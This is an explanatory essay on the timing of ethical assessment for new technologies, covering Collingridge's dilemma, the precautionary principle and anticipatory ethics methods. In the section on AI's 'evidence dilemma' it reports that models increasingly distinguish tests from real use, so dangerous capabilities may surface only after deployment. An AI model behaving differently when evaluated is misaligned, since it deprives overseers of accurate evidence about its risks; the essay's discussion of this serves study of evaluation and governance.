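# Ethical Assessment of New Technologies Before or After Deployment

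## Why timing is a problem for the ethics of new technology

Ethical assessment of a new technology asks whether the technology will wrong people or damage something they value, and what its makers, users and regulators ought to do about it. The people who do this work disagree about when to do it. Before the first social media platforms opened to the public, for example, anyone could have asked what they would do to their users' mental health and to democratic life, but researchers began to find out only once the platforms were part of ordinary life. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Predicting the traffic jam not the automobile*, suggests that with earlier knowledge society might have designed and regulated social media differently, instead of having to catch up with the effects. Much of the disagreement about timing is over whether anyone could have had that knowledge.

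### What "before" means

An emerging technology is one still in development or early use, whose social effects nobody can yet judge from experience. The philosopher of technology Philip Brey (2017) described such technologies as partly still a promise, with few products and little social or economic impact so far. His examples included synthetic biology, service robots and the Internet of Things. The boundary is not sharp. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, draws it by operational experience. By this test, Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a built-in computer, was surely experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. Nuclear power is only partly experimental, because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but have very little experience of storing waste that must stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

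The ethical concern is normative risk, the possibility that a technology will wrong people or damage something of value, such as autonomy, fairness or democratic legitimacy, even if it works as designed. For example, a camera network that recognises every face correctly may still make people afraid to join a protest.

Deployment is the release of a technology for general use. Proactive assessment, also called ex ante assessment, takes place before deployment, while post hoc assessment takes place afterward and responds to observed effects. Two kinds of trial, prototypes and pilots, also usually come before deployment. A prototype is an early working version that its builders use to learn from. In a pilot, a limited group uses the technology in real conditions for a limited time.

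Suppose a company writes software that advises nurses which patients to see first. It tests a prototype on old hospital records, runs a three-month pilot on one ward, and then sells the product to any hospital. If ethical assessment is required before deployment, the company can still run both trials, and assessors can use the results as evidence. If it is required before any experiment, assessors have to rely on argument, analogy and forecasts alone. People conflate these two requirements when they say that ethics must come first. One can consistently accept the first and reject the second, though even a small trial can wrong the patients on the pilot ward.

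### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of the timing problem comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He started from two conditions for avoiding a technology's unwanted effects. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes these conditions and turns them into a formal argument. The conditions tend to hold at different times. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, but by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

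Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but no one could have predicted air pollution, the trouble with lead in petrol, or the effects of mass motoring on social life. Decades later these effects were well known, but changing the car meant changing a great deal else. Collingridge called the early lack of knowledge the prediction horn of the dilemma, and the later difficulty of control the control horn.

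The control problem comes from entrenchment, the growth of investments, habits and interests around a technology that makes it hard to change or withdraw. Part of the cause is technical, since technologies come to depend on one another and no one can alter one alone. Planners' behaviour also contributes. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, revisit an example from the energy sector that Collingridge called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a shortage assume generous growth in demand and build the supply to meet it. Consumers adjust to plentiful energy and use more, so the forecast comes true, and efficiency or small-scale generation still seems riskier. Collingridge found the problem at its worst in technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and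 the US space shuttle. He also blamed over-optimistic experts who work for the organisations that commission a technology. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but mostly neglect this political side.

The dilemma has not always held in the decades since it was proposed. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, calls the extreme version, that control is impossible, clearly refuted by history. A new technology may do damage in a familiar way. A new type of engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators can work out the consequences before it goes on sale. Civil aviation, by contrast, is safe because a limited number of competent organisations run it and have built precaution into equipment, training and routine. The article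 finds risks much harder to manage where they depend on how people, societies and governments respond to an innovation, or where the technology is a diffuse capability with no clear boundaries.

Most normative risks seem hard to predict before a technology is in use, because whether it erodes autonomy or fairness depends largely on what people do with it. The timing problem is therefore probably worse for ethics than for pollution, which supplied many of Collingridge's cases. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, found that his book mentioned ethics only in passing.

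### Keeping technology correctable

Collingridge thought that attempts to solve the knowledge problem would fail, but he did not think the dilemma left people helpless. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that nobody can ever fully justify a decision, and that people should therefore expect to be wrong and arrange things so that mistakes are easy to correct. He called a decision "highly corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly and at low cost, and when the mistake does only small damage that they can soon undo.

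On Collingridge's view, developers should keep alternatives open rather than stake everything on one design. They should prefer options with a low control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision has turned out badly. Where they cannot know that cost, they should prefer options with low fixed costs, because there is less to write off. They should also prefer many small units to a few very large ones, though Collingridge admitted that small units give up economies of scale and that flexibility is generally expensive.

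De Jong (2025), in *Ethics Readiness of Technology*, objects to this remedy partly because designing for flexibility itself takes foresight. A designer who wants to leave room for later ethical correction has to guess which features people will want to correct, so the knowledge problem remains. Croy had made a similar point about money. If no one in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, no one could estimate the cost of monitoring it, so the advice to take the most correctable path would have been useless to a car maker choosing between designs.

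Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That seems right, since lead times, unit size and fixed costs are apparent from the design. But a developer can use this only to rank designs by flexibility, not to decide how much flexibility is worth having. Croy replies that this depends on how bad the mistakes are likely to be, which someone has to predict. He adds that when a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course can be the reasonable one.

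De Jong also objects that later adjustment cannot repair every harm. Her example is a large quantum computer, which could undermine the security protocols that now protect digital communication. Because the danger lies in the machine's core capability, no adaptable design would fully remove it. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge's own rule for such cases was to avoid decisions that people cannot take in small steps. To follow this rule, however, someone must recognise such a decision in advance. Liebert and Schmidt doubt that anyone could follow it strictly, since people might then develop no new technologies. Flexibility therefore reduces how much people need to foresee, but they still need to know roughly which harms would be irreversible.

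### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

How well anyone can foresee a technology's effects depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. In 2001 the European Environment Agency distinguished cases by what was known and when. Asbestos is its example of risk, because the diseases that the dust causes and their probabilities have both been known since 1965. Antibiotics in animal feed are its example of uncertainty, because scientists have known since 1969 that the practice might breed resistance in humans, but not how likely that was. Ignorance means not knowing which outcomes are possible, as was the case for the motorist of 1908.

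Decision analysis traditionally deals with risk and uncertainty. In *Grappling with Ignorance*, Roy and Zeckhauser (2015) treat ignorance as a third condition that needs its own frameworks. Under risk, an assessor can multiply the size of a harm by its probability and compare the result with the benefits. Under uncertainty, the assessor can still list the harms and guard against those society could not bear. Under ignorance, the harm that matters may be missing from the list, and calculations about the listed harms will not reveal it.

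Collingridge assumed that decisions about young technologies are made under ignorance. Croy objects that ignorance comes in degrees. Collingridge gives no test for when a technology counts as new, and Croy offers the electric car in 1990 as a doubtful case. Nobody could predict everything that would follow from its adoption, but analysts could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. This correction is fair and makes the dilemma somewhat less severe. It also means that how early an assessment can usefully start has to be judged for each technology.

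### From mature to emerging technologies

For a long time ethicists avoided the knowledge problem by assessing technologies after deployment. Philip Brey's *The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025) describes the ethics of technology in the early 2000s as fragmented and mostly reactive. Computer ethicists wrote about privacy, hacking and the digital divide, which all concerned systems already in wide use, while other specialists dealt with medicine or the environment. Few policymakers paid attention to this work.

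In 2005 the philosopher James Moor argued in *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies* that genetic technology, nanotechnology and neurotechnology were about to bring further revolutions on top of the digital one, that these revolutions would reinforce each other, and that ethics as usual would be inadequate. He wanted ethicists to work closely with scientists and engineers and to develop better tools of analysis. He also wanted ethics to be dynamic. *Moor on Ethics for Emerging Technologies* summarises this as an ongoing process before, during and after a technology's development.

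The field responded mainly by working on assessment before deployment. Brey himself proposed anticipatory technology ethics in 2012, one of many methods that describe plausible futures and assess them in advance. De Jong cites a 2018 review that counted 35 methods for practising ethics in research and innovation, none of them dominant. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative and the European Union's research programmes paid for studies of ethical and social implications, and governments and companies hired ethicists. Brey concludes that the field has become more cohesive, more proactive and more useful to policy. He took part in the change he describes, and his evidence of progress is the new methods, funding and posts. This evidence shows that ethicists now start earlier, but it is harder to establish whether the technologies turned out better as a result. Van de Poel thinks that anticipation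 will always leave surprises, and prefers to treat the introduction of a technology as a social experiment, run deliberately and in gradual steps.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

Writers on AI still describe the problem much as Collingridge did. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, uses his dilemma to frame the question of when to act. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) names two ways out of it: keep regulation flexible enough to change as people learn about a technology, or try to predict the possible futures as early as possible. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that because companies continuously deploy AI in high-stakes sectors, people may recognise a bad consequence only after significant harm. It also argues that human decisions and institutions produce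 the dilemma, so it is not a law of nature.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed to the risks. Collingridge wrote mostly about technologies that become hard to change, and the report adds that hasty rules can become hard to change as well.

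Testing before release does not fully resolve the dilemma for AI, because a system's performance in tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. The same source calls this an evaluation gap. Models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after deployment. In 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. This was a decision under uncertainty in the strict sense, because the companies knew the possible harm but not its probability. Some releases cannot be reversed, because a developer who publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall them. De Jong's point about harms that cannot be corrected later therefore applies to software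 that anyone can already download.

One position is that people should identify a technology's ethical risks before deploying it. The other is that people can work out good practice only by using prototypes, so experiments cannot wait for all the answers. Another question is who should lead the assessment, and how much authority to decide expertise gives practitioners, the people skilled in the activity that the technology would enter or change.

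## The argument for assessing a technology before deployment

People who want ethical assessment before deployment usually argue from what may go wrong afterward. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some of the harms that new technologies do are irreversible.
2. Entrenchment makes a technology more expensive to correct the longer people use it.
3. Deployment exposes people to risks that they have not agreed to bear.
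4. Developers can change a design more cheaply early on than late.
5. Therefore, people should identify a technology's ethical risks before deploying it.

The premises about irreversibility, entrenchment and design costs are empirical, and evidence could show that they are false for a particular technology. The premise about agreement is partly empirical, since anyone can check whether a developer asked the people exposed, and partly moral, since it counts against deployment only if exposing people without their agreement wrongs them. The conclusion is about what people should do, which facts alone cannot establish, so the argument needs another moral premise. One that few would reject is that people ought to avoid wronging others when they can do so at little expense. The argument also holds only if people who look for risks early find at least some of them, which depends on how accurate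 ethical forecasts are.

### Testing the premises

Some harms are irreversible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that the dust caused lung disease. By the time scientists had the proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies while a useful drug waits for approval. Irreversibility therefore does not by itself favour waiting, but it is a reason to find out which harms of deployment and of delay are irreversible.

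Entrenchment affects software as well as power stations. *Computer Scientists Can’t Treat Social and Ethical Impacts as an Afterthought* (2022), an article from Stanford University's research institute HAI, gives the example of third-party cookies, small markers that track what a person does on a website. Their designers wanted to make transactions such as online shopping easier, but data harvesters soon used them to follow people around the web. John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, says that if researchers had considered privacy at the outset, they could have built in more protection before cookies became a universal standard. That is easier to say with hindsight, but cookies would have been easier to change when they were a prototype that a few people were testing than once every website relied on them.

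The premise about agreement matters because risk managers typically add up harms and benefits without considering who bears them or whether those people chose to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers regard this as a basic fault, because the people who gain from a risky activity are often not the people who would suffer if it went wrong. The objection covers normative risk as well as physical danger, since emerging technologies can also harm moral interests such as confidentiality, as Beyleveld and Brownsword note in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*. Early assessment can show a developer whom to ask, and about what, but it does not supply the missing agreement. A panel of ethicists could list every risk of a face-recognising camera network without consulting anyone who will walk past the cameras.

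The premise about design costs has supporters in several fields. Kallhoff (2017) argues in *Safer by Design and Trump Rights of Citizens* that ethical concerns should guide the manufacture of nanomaterials, instead of coming up once the products exist. Her model is "privacy by design", in which engineers treat privacy as a requirement from the start. But an early change saves money only if the developer knows which change to make. Suppose that a safeguard costs €1 million at the design stage and €10 million after release. If these are the only costs, adding it early saves money on average only when the chance of needing it is above one in ten. If the flaw would also do €90 million of damage before anyone corrected it, that threshold falls to one in a hundred. Cheaper design changes are therefore a fairly weak reason for precaution on their own, but a much stronger one when the possible harm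 is large.

### The National Academies on computing research

The US National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) applies the argument about design costs to computing research as a whole. The National Academies advise the US government on science, and the study was sponsored by the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computing research. The committee included Hennessy and other computer scientists, as well as social scientists and philosophers. It observed that computing research reaches millions of users faster than research in most other fields, and that its effects are often larger than anyone expected. It concluded that researchers who fail to consider consequences early make ethical and social harm more likely. It compared ethics with computer security, which engineers have learned to plan from the beginning because it is hard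 to add afterward.

The committee made eight recommendations. It wants researchers to work with ethicists and social scientists from the start of a project. If a project aims to benefit society, researchers should also involve the people it will affect, from the first design through testing, deployment and redesign. Otherwise they may build systems that work well for themselves and their colleagues but badly for everyone else. Researchers should publish the limitations of their data sets and software, including the risks of using them for other purposes. Funders should require research proposals to deal with ethical questions throughout, rather than in a separate section. Journals and conferences should encourage researchers to report unexpected consequences.

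This is weaker evidence for early assessment than it looks. The committee treats the idea that early correction is easier as a well-known design principle and does not measure the savings. It also admits that there is "little if any empirical data" on whether its recommended steps work. Its members relied on their own expertise, the experts they heard and some promising early efforts, and they ask others to evaluate the results. The report therefore shows that experienced people find the argument convincing, but not how much harm early assessment prevents.

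The committee's demands are also moderate. In its eight recommendations, it never tells researchers to stop building, though it does ask publishers to set criteria for whether and how researchers should release their software and data. The National Academies accept that researchers cannot eliminate every ethical problem. Hennessy told Stanford HAI that the aim is to make researchers aware enough to recognise an ethical trade-off when they meet one, not to survey every possible problem.

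### Look first, resolve first, or do not build

Someone who says that ethics should come first may mean any of three things:

- **Look first.** Search for the ethical risks before deployment.
- **Resolve first.** Before deployment, also find an acceptable answer to each serious risk.
- **Do not build.** Make no working version until those answers exist.

All four premises support searching for risks before deployment. A search costs little compared with most development projects, exposes nobody to the technology and leaves every option open. Even someone who doubts that ethicists can foresee much could accept this argument, because finding one irreversible harm in time may justify the expense of many searches that find nothing.

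Resolving ethical questions before deployment demands more than assessing them. It assumes that people can settle a risk before they have seen the technology in use, and that delay will do less damage than releasing the technology with the question unresolved. Both assumptions may hold when the harm is irreversible. When developers could correct the harm quickly, monitoring may be enough. People may never agree on some ethical questions, such as how much privacy to give up for safer streets, so a rule that requires resolution must specify who decides and what standard the answer must meet.

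The premises give the least support to a ban on building. Entrenchment comes with investment and widespread use, which a laboratory prototype does not have. The point that early changes are cheap applies only once a design is under way. The developer of a small pilot can ask the participants for their agreement, though perhaps not everyone else the pilot affects. Only irreversibility can sometimes apply to the first working version, as with de Jong's quantum computer, where a single machine might be enough to do the damage. Justifying a ban on building therefore requires arguing separately, for each technology, that making it is already dangerous. The National Academies stop well short of a ban, asking the computing community to ensure that researchers consider consequences and address them "appropriately" from the start.

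### When anticipation is most needed

Looking ahead takes time and expertise, so it helps to know where to spend them. Philosophical work on anticipating the effects of AI identifies four conditions under which the need for foresight is greatest. The technology is progressing rapidly, a discovery could be deployed across society soon after it is made, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can do something in advance to change the outcome. The first three conditions affect how much society needs foresight, while the fourth determines whether foresight would be useful.

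General-purpose AI models meet all four conditions. In 2022 many people still described AI as a collection of narrow skills, such as playing chess, but a single model can now write, program and carry out long tasks. A company can send a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a software update. The possible outcomes include much faster economic growth and a lasting advantage for cyberattackers over defenders. Developers can influence these outcomes because they choose how a model behaves, which safeguards it has and what products to build with it. The short gap is the most doubtful condition, since many organisations take years to rearrange their work around a new tool. But deployment can be almost immediate where a model fits into software people already use.

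A new vaccine of an established type does not meet these conditions. Hennessy himself says that a vaccine may have unwanted side effects but doctors will use it for one specific purpose, whereas people can put code to uses its author never considered. A vaccine's outcomes therefore vary less. Clinical trials usually take years, so much of the evidence arrives before deployment. Regulators can approve, restrict or refuse the vaccine, but nobody can adjust its side effects to suit society's values the way a developer can adjust a model.

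The vaccine still needs assessment, because it could irreversibly harm people who trusted it. But its assessors can mostly wait for measurements, while assessors of AI often have to reason before measurements are available. The four conditions are less helpful with mixed cases such as nuclear power, which has a wide range of possible outcomes, including catastrophe, but develops slowly and takes a long time to deploy. The conditions include no weights or thresholds for deciding how much anticipation such a case needs.

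### The precautionary principle

Lawyers and philosophers have had a similar argument for decades about the precautionary principle, which people often sum up as "better safe than sorry". The principle grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and versions of it now appear in many international agreements. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein places these versions on a scale from weak to strong.

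The standard weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under Principle 15, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures. Sunstein calls the weak version a truism, but a useful one because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly one in five Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until its seriousness was certain.

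The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, goes further and says that the proponent of an activity, not the public, should bear the burden of proof. The strong version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein attacks requires regulation of any scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The strictest form he lists, which he takes from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, prohibits an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

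The weak version fits well with looking first, because under it developers can't dismiss a risk merely for being unproven. The prohibitory version amounts to resolving first if the "activity" is selling a product, but it becomes a ban on building if the activity is making one.

Most official versions of the precautionary principle concern health and the environment, so extending them to normative risk takes some care. Jeroen Hopster notes that defenders of precaution usually require a threat to be plausible before anyone acts on it, which the philosopher Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement". Toxicologists can test a chemical on animals or cells to see whether it is plausibly harmful. There is no comparable test for whether a technology will damage people's autonomy, so assessors have to rely more on argument and experience with similar technologies.

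### Jonas on bad forecasts

Some writers trace the idea of precaution to the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993). In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology had changed the task of ethics. He wrote that human actions now had effects so large and distant that people had a duty to seek knowledge on the same scale as their power, though he did not expect them to succeed. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) explains that Jonas thought the power of technology had exceeded anyone's ability to predict its results, and that this uncertainty would never go away.

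Jonas's answer, in a book published in German in 1979, was that when forecasts disagree, people should listen to those that warn of catastrophe. *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the English edition, defines the basic duty as acting in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". A gambler may risk his own money, but nobody is entitled to risk the existence of humanity, however good the odds. If people heed a false warning, they lose some progress that they can perhaps make up later, whereas if they ignore a true one, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

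Jonas called this way of thinking the heuristics of fear. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) writes in *The Heuristics of Fear* that people recognise what matters to them when they perceive that it is at stake. Fear therefore helps to identify values as well as dangers, which makes it useful for finding normative risks. Jonas also thought it unjust to mock forecasters whose warnings do not come true, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books).

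A standard objection is that people who always favour one kind of evidence will end up with distorted beliefs. Defenders reply that a scientist wants to keep false claims out of the body of knowledge, while a regulator may reasonably worry more about missing a real danger than about raising a false alarm. Decision theory also offers some support. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* gives two possible grounds for attending to the worst case. One is that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is that worse scenarios deserve more attention in their own right.

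These replies seem good enough for threats to human survival, which were Jonas's main concern. They are much less convincing for ordinary products, where a false alarm also hurts people. Guillaume stresses that Jonas's duty is absolute, whereas governments are supposed to revise precautionary measures as scientists learn more. Jonas's rule also gives no guidance when there are warnings of catastrophe for both choices.

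### The objection that precaution forbids itself

Sunstein builds on this last difficulty. His main criticism is that the strong principle gives no guidance, not that it is too cautious. He argues that every available course, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a principle that forbids risky courses forbids all of them.

Precaution can do harm by depriving people of benefits. Requiring extensive testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from them, a problem critics call the drug lag. Precaution can also create substitute risks. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government proposed a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its environmental agency worried that the cost would close some local water systems and that people would then dig private wells with even more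 arsenic in them.

Sunstein thinks that people overlook these effects for psychological reasons. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. The principle then seems to give clear guidance because they consider only some of the risks.

The same objection applies to ethical assessment. If a hospital delays software that advises nurses which patients to see first, it avoids any unfairness the software would bring, but it keeps the present system, in which tired nurses may already be making unfair decisions. A strict ban on unresolved ethical risks would rule out both the software and the present system.

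### Replies to the objection

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, defends precaution but rejects several of the usual replies to the paradox. One reply is to ignore risks below some threshold of evidence, but this does not help when the harms of the precaution also pass the threshold. Per Sandin suggests judging a precaution only against the danger that matters in the context. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is taking precautions against infection, not against the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel answers that there is no good reason to leave resistance out of the decision. Holm, in *Reply to Sandin*, also argues that attention to context does not remove the paradox.

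Others appeal to the common view that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel replies that a regulation is itself an action, so a government whose regulation causes harm has also done harm. This seems right about governments but less clearly right about developers, because a company that holds back a product is usually declining to act. The duty not to harm may therefore justify more caution in a developer than in a regulator.

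Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases where it is most plausible. He starts from the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is too cautious. If one option pays either 7 or 6 and another pays either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, although the second is only slightly worse at its worst and far better at its best. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner would apply maximin only when four conditions hold:

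- nobody has reliable knowledge of the probabilities;
- people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
- those outcomes are realistic.

A food colouring that might cause an incurable disease could meet these conditions, since people lose little by doing without it, but a cancer drug with the same possible side effect would not, because patients care very much about what they would gain from it.

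Gardiner's version avoids the paradox. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) reports growing support for similar principles that deal only with possible catastrophes. Steel objects that Gardiner's version covers only easy decisions. Almost everyone would accept a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, but most real decisions involve hard trade-offs.

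Steel argues that a precaution should be proportional to the threat, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement. For example, a rule to ban anything that might cause irreversible harm could require banning a new drug. But the ban might also cause irreversible harm to untreated patients, so the same rule would forbid the ban and therefore fails the consistency requirement. A rule with a stricter standard of evidence might pass, such as one that says doctors should use a feasible alternative when there is scientific evidence that a drug does irreversible harm.

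The consistency test answers the charge of incoherence. But it requires examining the harms of waiting as carefully as the harms of going ahead, so precaution no longer favours delay automatically. Sunstein largely accepts precaution of this sort. He describes the European Commission's 2000 guidelines, which call for examining the benefits and costs of both action and inaction, as generally quite sensible. Tomasik reaches a similar position in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*. He rejects rules that put a much heavier burden of proof on one side, but finds that an even-handed comparison of expected gains and losses still justifies great caution about novel, transformative technologies.

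The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a product's risks. If the law treats a product as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to investigate. Requiring the maker to provide evidence of safety, to a stated standard well short of certainty, gives it a reason to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to share the burden: opponents must offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and proponents must supply certain information before they get approval. A regulator could impose this requirement on developers without forbidding them to build anything.

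## How ethical foresight is done and how often it is right

Identifying ethical risks before deployment requires forecasts, as does comparing the harms of going ahead with the harms of waiting. Ethicists have many methods, known together as anticipatory ethics, for making and using these forecasts, but they have published much less about how often the forecasts come true.

### Brey's method

Philip Brey's anticipatory technology ethics is useful to study in detail because it borrows from several other methods. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) distinguishes two ways of dealing with an unknown future. Ethicists can consider only a technology's generic features, which will appear in nearly all its uses. For example, people knew early on that any form of nuclear power would leave radioactive waste. Ethicists can also forecast particular products and uses, which raises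 many more issues, but some of these will concern products that never exist. Brey wants ethicists to look for both kinds of issue, and he divides the work into three levels.

The technology level covers a collection of techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. Whether genetic engineering violates the dignity of life is a question at this level. The artefact level covers what people make with the techniques, such as reactors, bombs and smoke detectors. A smartphone that passes on its owner's location raises a question at this level. The application level covers how particular people use an artefact in a particular setting. A computer game raises an issue at this level if it makes lonely people lonelier but does other players no harm. Brey thinks that nuclear weapons probably raise graver issues than nuclear technology as such, and he does not assume that the most general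 questions matter most.

Each level needs its own forecasts. Engineers can describe the technology and where it is heading. For artefacts and applications, Brey tells ethicists to begin with existing forecasting studies and then question experts, including historians, sociologists and marketing specialists. If that is not enough, they should make their own forecasts by asking how each technique might combine with others, who would want the result, and whether anyone could supply it. Even science fiction may suggest ideas, provided someone checks whether they are feasible. Brey admits that the resulting list will always be incomplete and will include some products that never appear.

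The ethicist then identifies issues by comparing these descriptions with moral values. A word like "privacy" is too vague for this, so Brey first restates each value as conditions that a design meets or fails. He provides a checklist of values under four headings: harms, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. No checklist is complete, and most would miss the suggestion that advanced robots should have rights. Brey therefore also recommends reading the ethical literature and asking the people affected what they value.

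The ethicist then evaluates the issues, judging how serious each one is, how likely it is to matter in society, and where values conflict. Recommendations are optional. The ethicist may suggest changes to engineers, assign responsibilities to designers, sellers and users, or advise policymakers.

### A worked example: brain-computer headsets

A consumer brain-computer headset picks up electrical activity in the brain, and its software turns the signal into commands for a game or another program. In *Proactive Ethical Design for Neuroengineering, Assistive and Rehabilitation Technologies*, Ienca, Kressig and colleagues (2017) report that other authors had found security weaknesses in headsets already on sale, which may conflict with users' privacy. They also describe a remedy that Bonaci and colleagues developed in 2015, the BCI Anonymizer, which builds a privacy filter into the headset itself.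 The case fits the steps of Brey's method well, although nobody involved was applying it.

At the technology level, engineers would tell the ethicist that every brain-computer interface must record brain signals, which raises a question about mental privacy before anyone has designed a product. At the artefact level, the ethicist might forecast a cheap headset that passes its whole signal to whatever software the owner installs. At the application level, the ethicist might forecast a game whose publisher searches the signal for information that the game does not need. Another application is a hospital's use of a similar device to help a paralysed patient communicate, where different people hold the data.

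The ethicist can identify the issue using Brey's definition of information privacy as the right to control access to personal information about oneself. The owner of this headset lacks that control, because she cannot see what the signal reveals or stop the game from reading it. In the evaluation, the ethicist would ask how much a publisher could really learn and what drawbacks a safeguard would have. For example, a filter that removed too much might make the device useless to the paralysed patient. The ethicist could sensibly recommend that designers release only the part of the signal that a program needs. The ethicist might also recommend making the headset maker responsible for the filter, since a game publisher could gain from a weak one.

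This case is weaker evidence for foresight than it first appears. Ienca and colleagues call the work on the weaknesses reactive because the headsets were already on the market. They call only the filter proactive. Bonaci and colleagues foresaw that a known flaw could hurt people, which is easier than foreseeing the flaw itself. To show that their filter prevented any harm, someone would have to compare people whose headsets had the filter with people whose headsets did not.

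### Problems in use, and values that change

TechEthos, a European research project that began in 2021, used Brey's method to study climate engineering, digital extended reality and neurotechnologies. According to *From speculation to reality* (Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023), the project found that the method left some of the foresight work optional, relied mainly on experts, and did too little to distinguish a technology's short-term effects from its long-term ones. The method also focused on harms at the expense of benefits, though decisions about precaution have to take both into account.

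Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, add that the method takes a lot of time and gives little guidance on where to find the material for it. Ethicists with different moral frameworks may also draw up different checklists and so find different issues in the same product.

Brey's method assesses future technologies by present values. Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding developed techno-moral scenarios because a technology may also change those values. The forecaster first describes the technology and the moral beliefs and rules that now apply to it. The forecaster then uses patterns of argument from earlier disputes to work out which controversies the technology may cause, and judges how people will most plausibly settle each one. One of their scenarios covers medical experiments on people in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, in which advances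 in molecular medicine gradually change what counts as acceptable research.

These scenarios can show an ethicist that a present objection may fade, but writing them requires forecasting moral opinion as well as technology. According to Floridi and Strait, successful methods tend to predict small, local moral changes more reliably than changes in institutions or general principles. Brey objects that the scenarios predict what people will argue about, which may differ from what deserves attention. Some important issues never become controversial because the technology is too opaque for the public to notice them. If people in a scenario stop objecting to surveillance, the forecaster also has to decide whether surveillance has become harmless or people have merely got used to a loss.

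### Matching the questions to the technology's maturity

De Jong argues that the right method depends on how far a technology has developed. She uses Technology Readiness Levels, a scale NASA devised to rate how close a technology is to use. In the European Commission's nine-level version, levels 1 to 3 run from basic research to a proof of concept, levels 4 to 6 cover testing and prototypes, levels 7 and 8 cover demonstration in real conditions, and level 9 is release to the market. De Jong pairs this scale with three Ethics Readiness Levels (low, middle and high), which rate how much detailed ethical scrutiny a technology can support.

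At the low level (technology levels 1 to 3), de Jong recommends "meaning-oriented ethics". The ethicist examines the visions and promises people attach to the technology, asking who is promoting them and who will live with the results. These visions already exist, so studying them requires much less guesswork than forecasting outcomes. At the middle level (4 to 6), the ethicist can also begin to forecast the outcomes of particular artefacts and uses. At the high level (7 to 9), outcomes become the main subject because evidence about them is available.

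In 2025 De Jong applied the scale to quantum technology. She placed quantum computing and quantum communication at technology levels 1 to 3, and quantum sensing, which uses quantum effects for measurement, between the middle and high levels. Ethicists should therefore mostly study the visions behind quantum computers but the practical effects of quantum sensors. She found that the literature does nearly the reverse, concentrating on the possible outcomes of computing and communication and somewhat neglecting sensing, which is closer to use.

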